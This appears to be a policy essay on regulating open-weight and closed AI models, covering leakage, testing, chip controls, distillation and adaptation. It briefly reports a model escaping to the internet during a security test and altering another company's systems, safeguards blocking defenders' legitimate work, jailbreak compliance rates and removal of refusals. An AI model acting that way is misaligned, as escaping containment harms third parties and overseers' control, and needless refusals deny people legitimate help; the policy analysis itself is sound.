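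A state's vehicle rules can spread to other states or shift emissions to them, depending on whether manufacturers can make up for cleaner cars in one place with dirtier ones in another. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations*, simulated limits on greenhouse gases per mile that California and 13 other states planned to adopt. Federal law separately limited each manufacturer's nationwide average. Selling cleaner cars in the 14 states improved that average, which let manufacturers sell more polluting cars in the other 36 and still comply. In the simulation, this cancelled more than half of the emissions reduction from new cars.

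DNA screening could spread in the way Vogel described. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements for market access may lead suppliers worldwide to screen even without a treaty, because they want American customers. A supplier that has built a screening system for some orders can run it on the rest at little extra cost. Esvelt told *Science* that he hopes the new policy will push companies to screen everyone. But Gammack's point about lost sales still applies, because a supplier may prefer not to screen private customers if some would leave for a supplier with looser screening. A supplier with no American customers can also ignore the policy.

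### Which features carry over to AI

Ease of substitution matters for AI too. A British business that lost its loan had to persuade a new bank to trust it, and leakage was still a third. Someone refused by a closed AI service can switch to another in minutes or download a model, so leakage could well be higher for uses such as AI-written fraud. Leakage also reached a third even though the branches had a small share of lending, which is a reason not to be reassured by uncovered developers' present share of AI use.

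The French manufacturers are a more hopeful precedent because they complied without giving up business. An AI developer can sometimes do the same. A safeguard that blocks only clearly malicious requests gives honest customers no reason to leave. But if a safeguard also blocks people investigating a break-in, they may switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

The chance to correct a mistake carries over least to AI. A bank regulator that discovers leakage can extend the rule to the uncovered branches, and the excess loans shrink as borrowers repay them. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but each tonne does only a little harm, and extending a carbon price reduces future emissions. Extending a rule to an AI developer that has already published a dangerous model affects only the developer's future models.

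DNA synthesis is the closest comparison for biological and other single-release hazards, but it resembles a closed model more than a published one. A DNA supplier can refuse each order and call the police, and a closed developer can do the same with each request. In both cases, a refused customer can go elsewhere. When Claude refused requests from the operator of the chikungunya platform, the operator sent them to a competitor. A developer that publishes a model loses the chance to refuse later requests, and an attacker doesn't have to guess which developers have published.

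A government could make safeguards a condition of selling an AI service, much as the EU charges for carbon at the border. That condition would not cover free downloads, because nothing is sold.

DNA screening can hinder even someone who uses an uncovered AI model. As ChinaTalk notes, a pathogen designed on a computer still has to be made, and the DNA supplier can check the order without knowing which model helped design it.

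## Proposals to close the gap or live with it

DNA screening works on a capability that has already spread, but most of the policy argument in 2026 was about an earlier step, the release of a model's weights. The argument peaked in July, when Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

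### Testing open and closed models alike

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, defended open weights on 24 July in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, and Microsoft's copy now lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the signatories.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect models to become safer when many researchers can examine them, as happened with open-source software. They ask policymakers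 to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Officials were reportedly considering barring American businesses from using Chinese models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

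He proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model poses cyber or biological dangers and whether it reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Release is irreversible, but testing first lets a developer hold back a model that fails.

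The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Both oppose prohibition, and the letter doesn't mention mandatory testing. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence takes years. The signatories' example is software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. Each side may be right about its own example. But waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense only when harms add up slowly enough for regulators to learn from the first cases, and a pandemic would not allow that.

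AI Central's *Cui Bono*, a commentary newsletter, points out that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic's commercial position. Many signatories' views also suit their commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models and several others host those models.

The most common objection to testing open models is that anyone can remove their safeguards afterwards, so a criminal will not be using the model that passed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can remove the safeguards on closed models too. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice and repair the damage. A better reply is that testers can remove the refusals first, as the Financial Times did with Llama 3.3, and measure what the model can do without them.

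MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more convincing when he argues for consistent testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests.

MacCarthy also accepts that testing must be backed by a ban on publishing weights. Critics answer that such a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that the same is true of laws against child abuse imagery, which governments are right to keep. He also argues that attackers would still need a library such as Hugging Face or a large cloud company, both of which are within reach of American law. This underestimates a determined group, which can share Kimi K3 on a couple of portable drives. A ban would work much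 better on a model that nobody had published yet.

American tests alone can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market and use that as leverage in talks with China.

Beijing may also act for its own reasons, and export controls there would reach developers that American and European regulators can't. In July, its Commerce Ministry reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about controls that could limit the transfer of weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets a later Chinese proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the flow of open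 models but has chosen not to for now.

### Duties on modifiers, libraries and cloud companies

A second set of proposals would regulate the people who handle a model after its developer has finished with it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines options for regulating downstream modifiers. It cites research in which most of the improvements studied raised a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable without coming near the European Commission's one-third criterion.

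Regulators could put duties directly on modifiers, such as registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the altered model, replacing any safeguards they had weakened and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues suggest limiting who is covered, for example by the modifier's number of employees or the computation used. A broader test would cover any modifier with reason to think the change raised the risk to an unacceptable level. That would include dangerous changes that used little computation, but it would leave a small firm unsure whether the law applied to it.

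Small firms would bear much of the cost. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. If 5,000 modifiers each had to pay $50,000 for testing, they would spend $250 million, nearly all of it on harmless products such as customer-service assistants. Williams and colleagues expect some firms to leave the market and others to ignore the rule if they think it is unlikely to be enforced. They also worry that there are too few experts to write and review so many safety assessments, and that a modifier may know too little about the original model to assess it properly.

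The people who cause the most concern, such as a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the modified model under a pseudonym, would probably not comply with a registration requirement.

Regulators could instead require the original developer to plan for modification. A developer that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune its model can vet them, limit how much they change the model, and withdraw access from anyone who trains it on weapons data. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. It can still test how dangerous the model becomes after likely modifications, and hold the original model to a stricter standard to allow for them.

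Williams and colleagues also consider relying on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits over harm. Lawsuits can deal with dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule, but only after harm occurs, and the victim would have to trace that harm to a particular modification of a model. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because that link is hard to prove.

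One proposal is to issue guidance now and, when writing laws for original developers, require them to reduce the risks from modification. Modifiers would have targeted duties only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order seems sensible, since only the original developer can filter the training data.

Model libraries and cloud companies are fewer and easier to find than the people who modify models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls and supports the growth of open models, also advises policymakers to look to the firms that provide access to models. A library could refuse to store a model that had failed its tests. A cloud company could check who was renting enough hardware to run one.

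A company that rents out bare GPUs usually can't tell which model a customer is running, and finding out would mean inspecting the customer's private work. Identity checks are less intrusive. They would help the police after an attack and might deter some customers from attempting one.

Duties on hosts would not affect models small enough to run on a home computer. They might therefore delay an attacker who can't get his own data-centre hardware by only about half a year, which is how far those models trail the largest ones. The delay would be shorter for a group that could rent hardware from a foreign company, and MacCarthy acknowledges that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem.

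### Restricting chips, distillation and access

Amodei's other two measures would restrict what rival developers need to catch up. China makes few advanced chips, and he argues that without American chips it can't build more powerful models than the United States. He wants to stop the sale of these chips to China and crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Both measures are meant to limit how many uncovered developers have a dangerous capability and to give defenders more time.

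The open letter partly agrees with him on distillation. It calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction but warns against treating distillation in general as theft. Separating the two may be difficult, since a start-up that trains a small model on a large one's answers uses the same technique as someone running a network of fraudulent accounts. A rule against the fake accounts would therefore be better than one against the technique.

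Writers in Just Security argue that export controls can gain time but can't decide who leads in AI, because open releases and the communities that modify them now spread innovation around the world. This objection is serious if the aim is lasting American superiority, Amodei's main reason for wanting chip controls. It matters less if the aim is to give hospitals more time to repair their software. The evidence from autumn 2026 is still too limited to show how much time the newest restrictions will provide.

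Chip controls work well before a model is released but do much less once it is public. The American rule on rented computing starts at about 750 H100 chips, while Kimi K3 needs perhaps 24 data-centre GPUs to run. A limit designed to stop a company from training a flagship model is therefore about thirty times too high to stop a criminal from using one. This is consistent with Khawam's argument that export controls still work only at the right chokepoints.

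An earlier American rule, from January 2025, shows how publication can undermine controls on weights. It restricted the export of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. It also exempted any closed model that took less computation to train than the most advanced published model, according to National Law Review. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, every closed model below that level would have been exempt. This has some logic, since guarding a closed model achieves little if people can download an equal one. But it let the least cautious developer set the level of control for everyone else. The Trump administration dropped the rule.

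The government's attempt to restrict access to closed models went badly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam describes. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the department had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help attackers. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

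Lawfare reports that the next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. Nobody has measured how many customers switched, and Zhipu must have been preparing the release well before the order. Still, the order gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that neither a government nor its developer could switch off, and GLM-5.2's refusals barely hindered hacking.

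The order's legal basis is also uncertain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to overturn it, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if the department can control remote access to a model, it could extend its authority to a wide range of cloud products.

### Preparing for the spread

Some researchers would put less effort into preventing the spread and more into preparing for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce after it first appears, so containing it would require increasingly intrusive controls. She proposes treating the time before it spreads as a buffer in which to adapt.

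*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for living with the gap. It divides defences into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for example, a government could make it harder for criminals to collect payment, and hospitals could patch their software and keep backups so that they can recover quickly. These measures work regardless of which model the attacker used or who made it.

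The lag in hacking ability is perhaps four to seven months, which is long enough for some defences but not others. A browser developer can use the best closed model to find flaws, then fix them and update most users within weeks. Users need the update quickly, though, because someone could use a model like GLM-5.3 to turn the published fix into an attack. Within a few months, a hospital with enough money and staff can set up offline backups and stronger logins, but it can't replace every old scanner that no longer receives updates.

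Biological defences take longer to put in place. The new American policy on DNA screening allows eleven months before it takes full effect. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer.

Toner's approach therefore fails for biology if governments wait for a dangerous model before they start. Nobody knows when a model will first give a novice serious help with a pathogen, but governments can start now because officials already know they would want DNA screening, better air filtration and faster vaccine production when it does.

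Early access for defenders, which Anthropic gave with Mythos Preview, is the part of this policy that frontier developers control. But access is of limited use if safeguards block defenders' work. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, safeguards on frontier models blocked its requests for help, and it finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Nvidia argues, in a blog post quoted by Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced models themselves lose time when speed matters most. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by verifying defenders before an emergency and loosening safeguards for them.

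The June export order also reduced the time defenders had to prepare. Fable returned on 1 July after nineteen days, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If the lag is four months, nineteen days is about a sixth of that time.

One objection to relying on preparation is that it moves the cost from a few rich developers to thousands of hospitals, water companies and small businesses. Another is that some attacks may have no good defence. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which answers the second objection better than the first. A government that chose this approach would need to pay for much of the work, since a small water company can't be expected to keep up with frontier AI.

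### Scheduling open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants American laboratories to release more open-weight models. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

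The aim is to draw users away from Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. The institute cites CAISI tests from 2025 in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Outsiders could also hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models about twelve times as often as agents built on the American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, so the weakness doesn't come from having open weights.

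This proposal would help honest users more than it would hinder dishonest ones. Businesses have no reason to remove a model's resistance to hijacking, which protects them, but criminals who want to remove a model's refusals can do so as easily with an American model as with a Chinese one. The proposal would also give criminals more models to choose from.

The institute admits that its models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' own intellectual property. It thinks models can meet all three conditions, but the range that does may be narrow. A model good enough to replace Kimi K3 for programmers would probably also be quite good at finding flaws in programs. The reply is that a model that only matches what is already available gives attackers little new, so a release schedule limited to models no more capable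 than the best existing open one would add little risk. That depends on evaluators being willing to fail a model even when a laboratory is due to publish one.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

A law that forbids a developer to publish a model until it passes a test in effect requires a licence to publish. The First Amendment makes such requirements hard to defend when they apply to speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections in case they are.

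The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's export licensing of it was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and no final decision on the point followed. The argument for protection is weaker for model weights, since programmers read source code to learn from it and hardly anybody reads billions of numerical parameters. But a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a stronger claim to protection than a company that uses them only to provide a service.

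The protections are well established. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof. A testing law could follow the same pattern, with published criteria, a deadline of perhaps thirty days and a prompt hearing before a judge. The delay would be small for a developer that had spent months training a model. The June order to Anthropic is a poor model because it was an unpublished letter with no stated criteria, although it restricted access to a service and not publication.

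### The case against wider coverage

Many opponents of new rules think that closing the gap would do more harm than leaving it open. Their most familiar argument is about competition. Two days before the industry letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, which said they depended on foreign open models as a cheaper alternative to frontier services. A rule that removed those models would leave the start-ups dependent on a few large suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

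Research would suffer too. Researchers were able to show in tests how easily models' refusals can be removed because they could download and alter the models. Few developers of closed models would let outsiders do that.

Concentrated power is a larger worry. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", as the Commerce Department had just done. Countries that depend on two or three closed developers also depend on the government that regulates those developers, and an open-weight model gives them some protection against both.

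The arithmetic of single-release hazards supports the sceptics in one respect, because most of the benefit of extending coverage comes from the last developers, who are the hardest to reach. In the earlier example, with five covered developers and twenty uncovered ones, the risk of at least one dangerous release was 88 percent. Covering five more reduces it only to 81 percent, while covering the last five, after all the others, reduces it from 52 percent to 22 percent. A government that stops halfway therefore takes on much of the burden of regulation but gets little of the safety.

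By the same arithmetic, wider coverage is worthwhile when a capability is new. If only one capable developer is uncovered, bringing it under the rule reduces the risk from 14 percent to 6 percent, and the compliance cost falls on one company that could afford to train a frontier model. The sceptics' objections are therefore more persuasive against broad duties on small firms and modifiers than against testing the next open model to approach the frontier.

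The table matches each proposal to the conditions under which partial coverage tends to fail: many capable uncovered actors, cheap copying, irreversible release, easy substitution and slow defences.

| Proposal | Conditions it addresses | Conditions it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tests for open and closed models | Irreversible release, where developers comply | Many uncovered actors, unless other governments join; cheap copying of models already published |
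| Duties on modifiers | Cheap copying, where the modifier is an identifiable business | Irreversible release; anonymous modifiers |
| Duties on libraries and cloud companies | Cheap copying and easy substitution, for models too large for a home computer | Small models, foreign hosts and private copies |
| Chip controls | Many capable uncovered actors; slow defences, by giving them more time | Cheap copying and irreversible release |
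| Action against distillation | Cheap copying of closed models; slow defences, by giving them more time | Copying of published models; independent development |
| Export licences for access to closed models | None directly | Easy substitution, which they may worsen |
| Early defender access, patching and DNA screening | Slow defences, and some of the harm whoever has the capability | Hazards with no defence, or with one that takes years |
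| Scheduled open releases | Easy substitution, among honest users | Cheap copying and irreversible release |
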